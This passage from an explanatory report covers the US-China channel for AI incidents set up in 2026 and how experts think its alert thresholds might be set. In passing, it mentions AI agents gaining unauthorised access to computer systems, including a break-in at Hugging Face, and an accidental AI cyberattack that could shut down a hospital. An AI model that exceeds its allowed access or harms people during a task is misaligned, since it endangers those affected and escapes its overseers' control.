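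In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a wider dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that the dialogue had begun and that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

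The specialists VOA interviewed expect different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. That would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face if it crossed the border. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson includes unexpected behaviour during research, the closest of these triggers to a capability surprise. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

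The Mythos test would not have triggered a warning on any of these views, except perhaps Sisson's, because the attack was only a simulation. Dangerous capabilities may instead come up in the wider dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Comparing methods would not oblige either side to share a particular test's results.
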